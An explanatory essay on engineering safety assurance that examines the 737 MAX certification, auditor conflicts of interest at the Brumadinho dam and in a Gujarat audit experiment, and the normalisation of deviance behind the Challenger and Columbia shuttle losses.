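The central mistake on the 737 MAX concerned pilots. Boeing gave this version of the 737 larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Flight-control software called MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

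In Boeing's early design, MCAS activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, one showing a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air and the other a strong acceleration. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the acceleration condition and let the software move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, repeatedly if necessary. A single faulty wing-angle sensor could now cause MCAS to push the nose down again and again.

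This happened on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

Boeing's safety assessment had covered the possibility of MCAS operating when it should not. Its analysts assumed that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving within seconds, correct it with switches on the control column and, if it kept moving, cut off its electric motor. Pilots had tried this in a simulator and coped, but the simulated fault included only the stabiliser's movement. A real sensor failure also set off a stall warning that shook the control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of them. The Lion Air pilots' manual did not explain MCAS.

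Boeing had earlier evidence against the assumption. Congressional investigators found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew this but did not tell the agency.

These employees had this role because the FAA delegates much of its certification work, authorising people on a manufacturer's payroll to check for compliance. It keeps its own engineers for the matters it considers most important. This makes sense when the agency has too few specialists and can tell which matters are most important, but with MCAS it could not. The FAA's test pilots knew that Boeing had made the software more powerful, but key certification engineers did not, and Boeing had not sent them a document describing the change. Engineers who knew only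 the early version had little reason to take the work back from Boeing.

A later accident resulted from a factory error rather than the design. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX climbing away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The certified design used four bolts to hold the plug in place, but workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to allow a repair, and nobody had put the bolts back. The workers had not recorded the removal, so nothing prompted an inspector to check the plug afterwards.

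The FAA responded by capping production of the MAX at 38 a month and sending a team to audit the factories for six weeks. The auditors found several cases where Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, had failed to control manufacturing. In autumn 2025, the FAA raised the cap to 42 and again allowed Boeing to issue the final airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, a power it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019.

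### Untested assumptions and changed designs

The safety arguments for the Nimrod, the 787 and the 737 MAX each relied on an assumption that nobody had tested in the relevant conditions. For the Nimrod, it was that a long flying record covered the refuelling equipment; for the 787, that a failing battery cell would not set off its neighbours; and for the 737 MAX, that pilots would recognise a fault within seconds. Each design had also changed since people analysed or tested it. A reader who looks only for errors can easily miss such a change, because every sentence in the safety document may still be true of the earlier design.

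Several organisations had also approved each argument, which made it look stronger than it was. On the Nimrod, one person reading the hazard log would probably have been enough to catch the problem, since the log showed H73 as open. The 787 needed a better test, because another careful reader of its analysis would have seen the same test result as everyone else. On the MAX, Boeing already had some of the evidence, and the FAA's engineers needed access to it more than another review of what they had.

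### Are safety cases the problem?

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that a requirement to argue that a system is safe encourages such mistakes. She set out her objections in a 2011 working paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and summarised them in 2014 on a mailing list for safety engineers.

Leveson's (2014) main objection to safety cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Somebody whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. In *NYTimes*, a list discussion named after a newspaper article, she added that reviewers have the same bias as the writers. She also doubted that regulators could find enough experts to judge each argument on its merits. She preferred prescriptive regulation, in which the authorities use past experience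 to decide what a company must do. In *NYTimes*, she argued that following a set process avoids the bias because the company does not choose which evidence to give the regulator.

The Nimrod Review supports her point about bias. Haddon-Cave complained that people writing safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe, and to give the answer the customer wanted. He also found the problem outside the armed forces. A former railway inspector had told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

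The fullest reply is Peter Wilkinson's *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Wilkinson spent ten years regulating the North Sea oil industry for the HSE and later helped design Australia's offshore regulator, so he was defending a system he had helped build. He objected most strongly to Leveson's statement that some industries had "much higher accident rates" after adopting safety cases, with offshore oil as her example. She gave no source, and he said the published North Sea figures did not support her claim.

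His own figures cannot settle the matter either. They begin in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory offshore, so they allow no before-and-after comparison. He also accepted that injury rates reveal little about major accidents, and that major accidents are too rare for anyone to separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes.

Wilkinson's better evidence is a 2003 research review that consultants wrote for the HSE. They found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards, because some companies had never before examined their operations in such a structured way. Views on whether safety culture improved were mixed. The review covered perceived benefits, which are weaker evidence than a fall in disasters, but it does identify how a safety case could help.

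He agreed with Leveson about confirmation bias, and said this was why British and Australian regulators challenged safety cases so rigorously. He thought the Nimrod was a poor test because its safety case system was seriously flawed. This objection is only partly convincing, because the Nimrod had an independent adviser who should have supplied the challenge but did not read the reports. His defence of safety cases assumes a capable and well-informed challenger, which is the hardest part to provide.

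Wilkinson has the stronger argument about prescriptive regulation. Leveson had cited American nuclear submarines as a success for the prescriptive approach, but one organisation runs that fleet and it has only a few classes of vessel. Offshore installations vary greatly in design, and dozens of companies operate them. Rules written for one may not suit another, and rule-makers cannot keep up with new technology. In the case of the 787, for example, the FAA had no adequate rules for lithium-ion batteries on large aircraft and little experience on which to base them. A set process also still depends on human judgement. Boeing's analysts followed a stepwise method, but they had to decide which failures could lead to a fire.

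In the 2014 discussion, Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, argued against Leveson. He asked in *NYTimes* why, if confirmation bias was such a serious problem, the company engineers who certify civil aircraft for the FAA did not suffer badly from it. The 737 MAX case is awkward for both of them because it suggests that those engineers may well have the same bias, and that aircraft certification does not protect against it.

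Researchers who favour safety cases have acknowledged problems with them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms as based on false premises, but find others plausible and acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, a guide to writing them, states that ineffective use is much more common than good practice.

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when properly used. He recommended that the ministry keep them, rename them "risk cases" and write them itself, with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft playing a major part. That December, Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, noted with approval that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for military aircraft, still uses the old name and has a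 chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

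## What changes when the auditor depends on the company it audits?

Boeing paid the engineers who checked much of its design work on the FAA's behalf. Many other companies choose and pay an outside firm, as an AI developer may do with its outside assessors. An outside firm looks more independent than a company's own engineers, but it may lose a customer if it reports a serious problem.

### What a severe finding costs the auditor

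Suppose the owner of a dam needs an engineer's signature every year to keep operating, and several firms can supply it. The owner picks one, agrees a fee, and decides a year later whether to hire it again. The firm loses nothing by giving a clean report, but if it reports that the dam is not safe enough, the operation may stop, and the owner can hire another firm next time and move its other engineering work there too.

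Fear of a collapse should discourage the firm from signing, but its effect can be weak. Suppose that refusing to sign carries a 50 per cent chance of losing €1 million in future profits, an expected loss of €500,000. If the dam has a 1 in 200 chance of failing each year, the chance of a failure within five years is about 2.5 per cent. Signing is then cheaper unless a failure would cost the firm more than about €20 million. A failure could easily cost a large firm more than that, but the manager who wants the contract renewed may not expect to bear the loss, and may sincerely believe that the dam is safer than it is.

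Auditors value a good reputation, but this is less likely to keep standards up in safety auditing than in many other trades, because outsiders cannot easily tell good work from bad. People who live below a dam, for example, know that it has a certificate but have not seen the calculation, and the dam will probably stand for years even if the engineer was careless.

The conflict of interest can distort the results even when no one lies or takes a bribe. Engineers estimate the strength of the ground from a limited number of tests, and someone who wants to keep a client may choose the more favourable of two defensible figures. If owners drop the strict firms and keep the lenient ones, the certificates will be too favourable even if every engineer believes what they sign.

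### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam collapsed at the Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. It held back tailings, the wet, finely ground waste from processing ore. The mud buried a dining hall belonging to the mine's owner, Vale, and killed 270 people. Brazilian reports often give 272, because they count two unborn children.

*Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, by four engineers (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019), explains the physical causes. The dam's owners had raised it ten times over 37 years by the upstream method, in which each new section rests partly on tailings already in place. The slope was steep, the tailings were heavy with iron, and the dam had too little internal drainage, so the water level inside stayed high even after Vale stopped adding tailings in 2016. Vale began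 installing deep drains in early 2018 but gave up after an incident with the fifteenth.

Loose, wet tailings can carry a load as long as their grains press against one another. If the grains shift and the water between them cannot escape quickly enough, the water takes the load and the material suddenly flows like a heavy liquid. Engineers call this liquefaction. At Brumadinho, the slope collapsed in less than ten seconds, and about three-quarters of the stored tailings, 9.7 million cubic metres, poured out within five minutes.

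A slope's factor of safety is the strength of its material divided by the strength it needs to stand. At a factor of 1, the slope is about to slide. Guidelines for dams commonly recommend 1.3 or 1.5, depending on the conditions assumed, because nobody knows the strength exactly. TÜV SÜD, the German testing company whose Brazilian subsidiary certified the dam, relied on a factor of 1.09, according to Folhapress's *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). By that figure, the dam was 9 per cent stronger than it needed to be to stand. If its actual strength was 10 per cent below the engineers' estimate, the true factor was 0.98.

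The two sides dispute which minimum safety factor TÜV SÜD should have applied. Relatives of the dead, who are suing the company in Munich, allege that it used lower safety standards than international ones. TÜV SÜD says its declarations complied with Brazilian law and technical standards. The Munich court has chosen a professor of geotechnics, the engineering of soil and rock, to advise on whether a factor of 1.09 was enough.

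### The declaration and the emails

A Brazilian mine owner must give the national mining agency a declaration of stability for each dam twice a year, and must stop operating any dam that lacks one. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary issued its declaration four months before the collapse. The claimants argue that refusing to issue it would have led to evacuations, restrictions on work at the mine and warnings to the public.

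State prosecutors in Minas Gerais allege that the declaration was false, and that TÜV SÜD's Brazilian staff and a German manager knew the dam was unstable but gave in to pressure from Vale. Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) reports that the prosecutors base this partly on internal emails from May 2018. The prosecutors also say that other certifiers had already pointed out risks at the dam. If so, Vale obtained from one firm a declaration that others might not have given.

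The claimants say that employees warned in the May 2018 messages that TÜV SÜD might lose contracts with Vale if it refused to certify the dam. Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026) reports both this allegation and TÜV SÜD's reply. The company denied any legal responsibility and said that qualified engineers in Brazil had prepared the declarations without the German parent company's involvement, and that the dam was stable when they issued them. It added that the authorities had inspected the dam in November 2018 and found no safety problems.

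One contributor to the collapse came after the engineers signed off on the dam. Robertson and colleagues concluded that heavy rain towards the end of 2018 had weakened the material above the water level. Their simulations indicated that this weakening could not have brought the dam down alone, but that slow internal movement under the high load could have. They called the dam "marginally stable". A safety margin should allow for a wet season, so the later rain at best partly explains why a dam the engineers had approved collapsed.

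TÜV SÜD also says that nobody has conclusively established a causal link between its certification and the collapse. One of its lawyers told the Munich court in 2021 that blasting was a plausible cause, according to Der Spiegel's *Dammbruch in Brasilien*. Robertson and colleagues ruled that out because the nearest seismograph had recorded no blasting that day before the collapse. They also ruled out the drilling under way on the dam, but Brazil's Federal Police blamed drilling that injected water into the structure. This disagreement matters more to the defendants than to whether the dam deserved its certificate, since a dam that one borehole could destroy also had very little margin.

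The American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleged that Vale had manipulated several safety audits since 2016 and obtained fraudulent stability certificates (SEC, 2022). Vale denied this (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety*, 2022). The case ended in March 2023 with Vale liable for $55.9 million (NYU Law).

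Vale's own inquiry, led by a former Supreme Court judge, found that since 2003 the company had held information pointing to the dam's fragility but had taken only limited and ineffective steps. Vale's general counsel responded that the report contained "no new facts, nor surprises" (Engineering News, *Vale says 'no new facts' in internal report on deadly dam disaster*, 2020). If the inquiry was right, Vale had other evidence of the danger, and the certificate was more useful to it as something to show the mining agency than as a guide to the dam's safety.

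### The cases in 2026

In the Munich case, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are seeking more than €600 million. In December 2026, the court began questioning TÜV SÜD's engineers about what they had known. The first, a Brazilian who also faces criminal charges in Brazil, said that staff had regarded the German engineer as something like a superior (finanzen.at's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* (2026)). He also said that he and the German engineer had not discussed technical questions. The claimants' lawyer says that Brazilian staff had doubts and showed the German engineer a presentation, and that the decision to certify followed immediately. The court will apply Brazilian law and probably will not rule until 2027.

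Criminal hearings against 16 people and the two companies opened in Belo Horizonte in February 2026 and are planned to run until May 2027. Deutschlandfunk's *Brasilien* (2026) reports that the individuals deny the charges. In June, engineers from Vale and TÜV SÜD asked Brazil's Superior Court of Justice to stop the prosecutions, arguing partly that the original charges did not mention the drilling that the police later blamed. Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho* reports that the judges unanimously refused and left the technical dispute to the trial.

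The same court had voted 3–2 in April to restore the charges against Fabio Schvartsman, Vale's chief executive at the time of the collapse. His lawyers say he had been in the post for only 17 months and had ordered audits of every dam on top of the regular ones. In December, they asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision (Pedroso de Campos, 2026, *Ex-Vale aciona STF para trancar ações por Brumadinho*).

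Munich prosecutors are separately investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager. German media have reported that the case could run out of time. The prosecutors attribute the delay to the size of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Brumadinho case will not show how much payment usually affects auditors, even if a court eventually accepts every allegation. The case involves one dam, which became famous because it collapsed. Nobody can observe what TÜV SÜD's engineers would have certified if someone other than Vale had chosen and paid them.

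An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to that comparison. Industrial plants had to submit environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this arrangement for some plants over two years and compared them with plants that kept it. Under the new arrangement, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central pool, and other people repeated some of their measurements.

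Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Plants with different machinery and fuels should produce readings scattered over a wide range. If the limit is 150 units, a cluster between 140 and 150 suggests that someone chose the readings to fall below the limit.

Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were not compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution, probably because owners had to consider how the regulator would respond to a report that might be accurate. An owner who can count on a passing report saves no money by running cleaner equipment.

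This experiment provides better evidence about incentives than any disaster can. Chance decided which plants got the new system, so a difference between the groups was unlikely to come from one group having more honest owners or older boilers. The study also included plants where nothing dramatic had happened, which accident investigators rarely visit. Most importantly, the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual chimney emissions.

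The researchers changed several things at once, so the overall result cannot show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors centrally and how much from auditors knowing that someone might repeat their readings. Anyone who copies the experiment by paying auditors from a pool, but doesn't check their work, might achieve much less.

It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to rare catastrophes. If an auditor reports 145 units of emissions from a chimney, a second person can measure the same chimney soon afterwards and may find 300. Emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but repeated mismatches soon expose a dishonest auditor. No similar measurement shows how likely a dam is to collapse. Suppose one dam has a 1 in 50 chance of collapsing each year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Both will very probably still be standing at the end of the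 year, so an auditor who wrongly passed the first will look just as competent as one who rightly passed the second.

Vale monitored the dam at Brumadinho closely, but its instruments for detecting movement inside the dam, the radar aimed at the dam's face and the water pressure gauges showed no significant change before the collapse. Drone footage from seven days earlier showed no sign of distress. Satellite images examined afterwards showed the face sinking by up to 36 millimetres a year, but a dam that was settling normally could have moved in the same way.

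A second engineer can still check a dam certificate by testing the material again and repeating the calculation. That takes far more skill than repeating a chimney reading, and two competent engineers may disagree. More than seven years after the dam collapsed, the Munich court is still seeking expert advice on whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough.

### What an outsider may not know

The best argument for letting auditors stay close to the company is that audits require skill. A tailings dam reflects decades of decisions, and much of the evidence about it sits in the owner's files. At Brumadinho, those files included drilling records, strength tests, water pressures and old photographs showing where water had stood near the crest. An engineer who has worked on the dam for years knows which of these records to distrust, while a randomly assigned engineer may spend the whole visit finding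 them.

Independent inspectors can miss hazards too. If the account TÜV SÜD gives in its defence is accurate, officials who did not depend on Vale for their next contract inspected the dam in November 2018, two months before it collapsed, and raised no concern. The Department of Energy's inspectors did not depend on Occidental either, and they missed the faults on Piper Alpha.

Outsiders can acquire the knowledge with enough time and access. Robertson and colleagues combined the old records with new laboratory tests and showed that the tailings could lose their strength suddenly. Some of the historical tests already showed signs of this, so an earlier reviewer with the same files might have noticed it. But the investigators knew the dam had failed and had video of the failure, which made it much easier to know what to look for.

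Senior managers depend heavily on the specialists who have this knowledge. Carlos Pires Brandão, one of the two judges who voted against restoring the charges against Schvartsman, pointed out that Vale had more than 500 dams. In remarks quoted in Gazeta's *STJ tem maioria para que ex-CEO da Vale volte*, he said that expecting the chief executive to go through the raw data for each would impose a duty of omniscience. This is a fair point about Schvartsman's criminal liability, but it also means that a specialist who skews a judgement to keep a client can mislead everyone above. Ordering more audits will not help much if the new auditors depend on the same client.

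Expertise and financial dependence often come together, because the firm that knows a site best is usually the one that has sold its owner the most work. They can be separated if someone other than the owner sets the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. An engineer could then study the same dam for ten years without fearing that the owner would end the contract. But the engineer would still spend those years among the owner's staff, hearing their explanations for each odd reading, and might come to find them convincing.

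## Why do people inside an organisation come to accept warning signs?

People who explain away an odd reading usually believe their own explanation. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how engineers and managers came to believe such explanations before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually redefine departures from expected performance as acceptable.

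Until then, according to *Astronomy* magazine, the dominant explanation was groupthink, in which members of a group put harmony ahead of their doubts. That explanation focuses on a meeting the night before the launch. Vaughan thought the important decisions had come years earlier, in routine technical reviews of the kind an auditor might examine.

### How damage to the seals became acceptable

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in sections. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with putty in front to keep burning gas away, and the second ring was meant to hold if the first failed. The Rogers Commission (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986) found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

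In a 1977 pressure test, the metal parts of the joint bent apart instead of closing as the designers had expected, which loosened their grip on the rings. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable". His branch chief then signed two memos objecting to the design and addressed to a superior, one of which warned of catastrophic failure. The Commission found no reply to either memo.

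On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring in one of the solid rocket boosters to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight or entered it in the Marshall Space Flight Center's system for tracking problems.

Vaughan returned to these early decisions in a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) that compares the losses of Challenger and Columbia. She largely wrote the chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history. The chapter argues that the first decision to tolerate damage was a turning point. Once engineers had concluded that the joint could survive some erosion, they took further erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

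More tests persuaded Marshall's managers that the second ring might not seal after the joint had bent. In December 1982, they moved the joint into NASA's most serious category, for parts that had no dependable backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so the agency granted itself a waiver the following March, less than a week before a launch. Several managers involved still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

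With the waiver, NASA had accepted the missing backup, and it soon used a calculation to accept the erosion too. After gas damaged rings in two joints in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so Marshall recorded that the damage need not hold up future launches. The original design had allowed for no erosion, but NASA now accepted up to 0.090 inches, with a safety margin of 0.005 inches (about an eighth of a millimetre). The calculation assumed that the ring had already sealed when the gas reached it.

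One of NASA's safety checks was probably adding to the damage to the booster rings. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped in air to test whether its rings leaked. Putty in the joint could hide a leak, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, enough to blow through the putty. The air left holes through which hot gas could later reach the ring. In the joints at the boosters' nozzles, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent after the first increase and to 88 per cent after the second. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA understood the connection but kept the high pressure, because a test at lower pressure could miss a ring that did not seal. An auditor could have confirmed that technicians had carried out every leak check without discovering that the checks were a likely cause of the erosion.

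In January 1985, a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet. Soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between sections, and for the first time heat affected a second ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely, but that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Thirteen days later, nobody mentioned the cold at the top-level review. The damage was mentioned once and described as acceptable, partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had officially decided two years earlier that it could not rely on the second ring.

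In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The second ring had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until engineers had either solved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that a low-pressure leak check had missed a badly seated ring, and that a higher-pressure check would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that the result should also have made him doubt the erosion analysis for the other joints.

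### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the recommendation by telephone.

The engineers had some evidence. They had squeezed a rubber ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening during ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test. But they had no measurements of how cold affected erosion. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said he could not quantify the danger but knew that the cold was "away from goodness".

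Mulloy pointed to the reasons Thiokol had given for earlier flights. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" he asked. Thiokol's managers left the call to talk privately and voted without the engineers to reverse the recommendation. When they returned, a Marshall administrator asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. That night the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, although NASA normally made its contractors show that a launch was safe.

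NASA's records contained more numerical evidence than the engineers presented. The Rogers Commission later published a table of every flight. Technicians had used the 200-pound leak check on all the joints between sections for 15 earlier flights, four of which flew with joints at 63°F or colder. All four had erosion, soot or heat marks on the rings in those joints, compared with two of the 11 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the six affected is about 1 in 90. The right cut-off is easier to choose in hindsight, and one of the cold flights had launched only 16 days before Challenger. Still, anyone who had sorted the flights by temperature would have had better evidence than a feeling.

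NASA's engineers usually examined each case of damage to the shuttle's O-ring seals separately, and there were flights without damage in between. After gas eroded an O-ring in August 1984, for example, the next two shuttles came back with undamaged seals.

### Schedules and structural secrecy

Vaughan thought that the engineers' habits of analysis only partly explained the outcome. In her book, she argues that a "culture of production" and "structural secrecy" also kept their view of the risk from changing.

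NASA had promised frequent, affordable flights and treated the shuttle as a working vehicle, though it was still experimental. Every mission produced technical surprises, so one more was not alarming. Schedule pressure affected which surprises received time and money. Engineers were working on a permanent repair for the joints, but nobody had classified the problem as a reason to stop flying, and launches continued. A manager who followed the official priorities could therefore neglect the joints without feeling reckless.

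Structural secrecy is the way an organisation's division of labour and reporting lines hide information, even if nobody means to. Vaughan had been thinking about the subject before the accident. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* reports that in December 1985 she was invited to write a conference paper on secrecy in organisations.

In the shuttle's readiness reviews, contractors certified their parts, project managers reviewed the certificates, and more senior managers reviewed the result. At each stage people shortened the material and agreed on a common position, so doubts disappeared. The papers for Challenger's final flight were several inches thick and did not mention the O-ring problem. The Rogers Commission found that the two most senior managers in the process did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the O-ring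 joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

The secrecy was incomplete, because Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the joints in August 1985. It described the lack of a good second seal as most critical, but also concluded that it was safe to keep flying, which gave officials a reason not to act on the warning.

### What a compliance audit would have found

NASA held the readiness reviews for Challenger on schedule and in the proper order, and managers collected the required signatures and closed the outstanding items. A congressional committee concluded that the reviews had worked exactly as NASA designed them, but could not stop a flight for a flaw that project managers had already accepted. Rae and Alexander, drawing on Vaughan, write that NASA willingly spent substantial effort on safety issues but was very reluctant to believe that it had real safety problems.

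An auditor who checked whether staff had followed the readiness procedure could therefore have passed it. But NASA did not follow every rule, although Vaughan's argument is often summarised as saying that everyone did. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the programme's managers about a launch constraint, and Marshall did not. Staff also processed the 1983 waiver outside the board that normally handled such requests, though representatives of the board signed it. An auditor who tried to trace a launch constraint from Marshall's files to the final review would have found that it was not reported there.

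NASA's safety staff might have done this, but they had little part in the decisions. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, according to the Rogers Commission.

### Foam and the loss of Columbia

NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint and reorganising before it flew the shuttle again. It then completed 87 missions without losing a shuttle. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.9 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

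The foam stopped ice from forming on the very cold tank. The original specification said that the tank must not shed debris, because even a thumbnail could mark the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Debris damaged more than 300 tiles on the first flight, in 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced what happened next, particularly at the bipod ramp, a thick wedge of foam near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle.

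| Flight | What happened | What NASA decided |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | First known loss of foam from the ramp | Closed the problem after repairing the tiles, without recording any correction of the cause |
| December 1988 | Debris from a booster knocked off a tile, and only a thick metal plate behind it may have prevented a burn-through | Changed the booster material |
| June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece came off the ramp area | One office called it an "accepted flight risk"; another said it was not a safety issue |
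| April 1993 | Debris damaged a large area of tile | Called the damage "in-family", meaning within past experience |
| October 2002 | Foam from the ramp gouged the insulation on a booster | Assigned someone to find the cause, but did not log a formal anomaly |

The last decision, how to classify the October foam loss, mattered most. NASA had to resolve a formal anomaly, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Its photographic analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as a formal anomaly, but managers chose a lower classification, set a deadline after the next flight, and then moved the deadline until after Columbia's. Because the rules no longer required staff to discuss the foam loss at Columbia's readiness review, a compliance auditor would have found nothing missing from the review documents, which do not mention it.

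At the review for the flight before Columbia's last, managers heard reasons to keep flying. One slide included the false claim that the foam ramp's design had not changed. It also cited the experience of the workers who applied the foam, although equally experienced workers had applied the foam that had just come off.

NASA's headquarters safety office added that there was a 99 per cent chance that the same area would not shed foam. The Board called the calculation "a sleight-of-hand effort". It covered only the 61 flights since the previous known loss, leaving out three earlier losses, and it counted the left and right ramps equally although only the left had ever lost foam. With two ramps per flight, one loss among 122 ramps would give about 99 per cent.

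The Board found seven losses from the left ramp in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 per cent. In 2002 NASA knew of only four, because Columbia's own loss had not yet happened and two others had gone unnoticed, but even four is nearly 6 per cent of those flights. The rate mattered because NASA wanted to launch ten shuttles in under 16 months to meet a deadline for the International Space Station. At 1 per cent a flight, the chance of at least one loss in ten flights is about 10 per cent. At 10 per cent a flight, it is 65 per cent. Most losses did no serious harm, so these are not the chances of a disaster, but managers who believed the 1 per cent figure had much less reason to hurry a repair.

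Once engineers learned of the strike on Columbia, they asked for pictures of the wing. Managers wanted them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, repeatedly described foam as a maintenance matter. The engineers had labelled their damage analysis incomplete and uncertain, but another manager left out these warnings when summarising it aloud for Ham's team. In 1988, by contrast, as soon as mission control learned of a debris strike, it told the crew to inspect their shuttle with a camera.

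### How good a test is Columbia?

The striking resemblance to Challenger supports Vaughan's theory less than it first appears to, because she largely wrote the chapter that draws the comparison and both accidents happened at the same agency. The flight records are better evidence than the chapter's interpretation, since anyone can follow the changing classifications without accepting her theory.

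The reforms after Challenger were also incomplete. NASA created a headquarters safety office but did not give it direct authority over safety staff at the space centres, who still reported to their centres' directors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how the shuttle budget then lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade and managers cut safety staff. Columbia therefore shows that the pattern can return after managers partly undo a reorganisation. It is less clear what would have happened if NASA had kept a strong, independent safety office.

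Before Challenger, engineers wrote increasingly worried memos about the seals for years, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no similar record for foam. NASA had expected tile damage from the beginning and budgeted for repairs, so it was easy to treat foam strikes as more of the same damage. An auditor looking for dissent could have found plenty in the booster files but very little about foam.

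After the Columbia accident, NASA promised to carry out all of the investigation board's return-to-flight recommendations. A critique published by SpaceRef complained that the agency had again adjusted its standards when they were hard to meet, by accepting a "best-effort".

### What other theories say an audit would miss

The British sociologist Barry Turner had described a similar process in the 1970s, in which a disaster incubates while people overlook the accumulating evidence because more pressing problems take up their attention. Auditors who shared that view of what was pressing would miss the hazard too. Turner's account fits Buncefield fairly well, since the HSE criticised the operators for not understanding what a vapour cloud explosion could do, but it fits Challenger less well, because engineers noticed the damage, measured it and wrote about it for years.

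The American sociologist Charles Perrow focused on the technology. His theory of normal accidents holds that in some complex systems, parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and problems spread before anyone can work out what is happening. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a relief valve stuck open and operators faced contradictory readings. If Perrow is right, auditors could inspect every component and still miss a dangerous combination. The shuttle accidents fit his theory poorly, because NASA had listed the failure of the booster joint as potentially fatal and had known since 1981 that debris hit the tiles.

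The theories can apply to the same accident. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, a paper mainly about AI companies, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that Three Mile Island's operators had also grown used to handling minor faults with informal workarounds.

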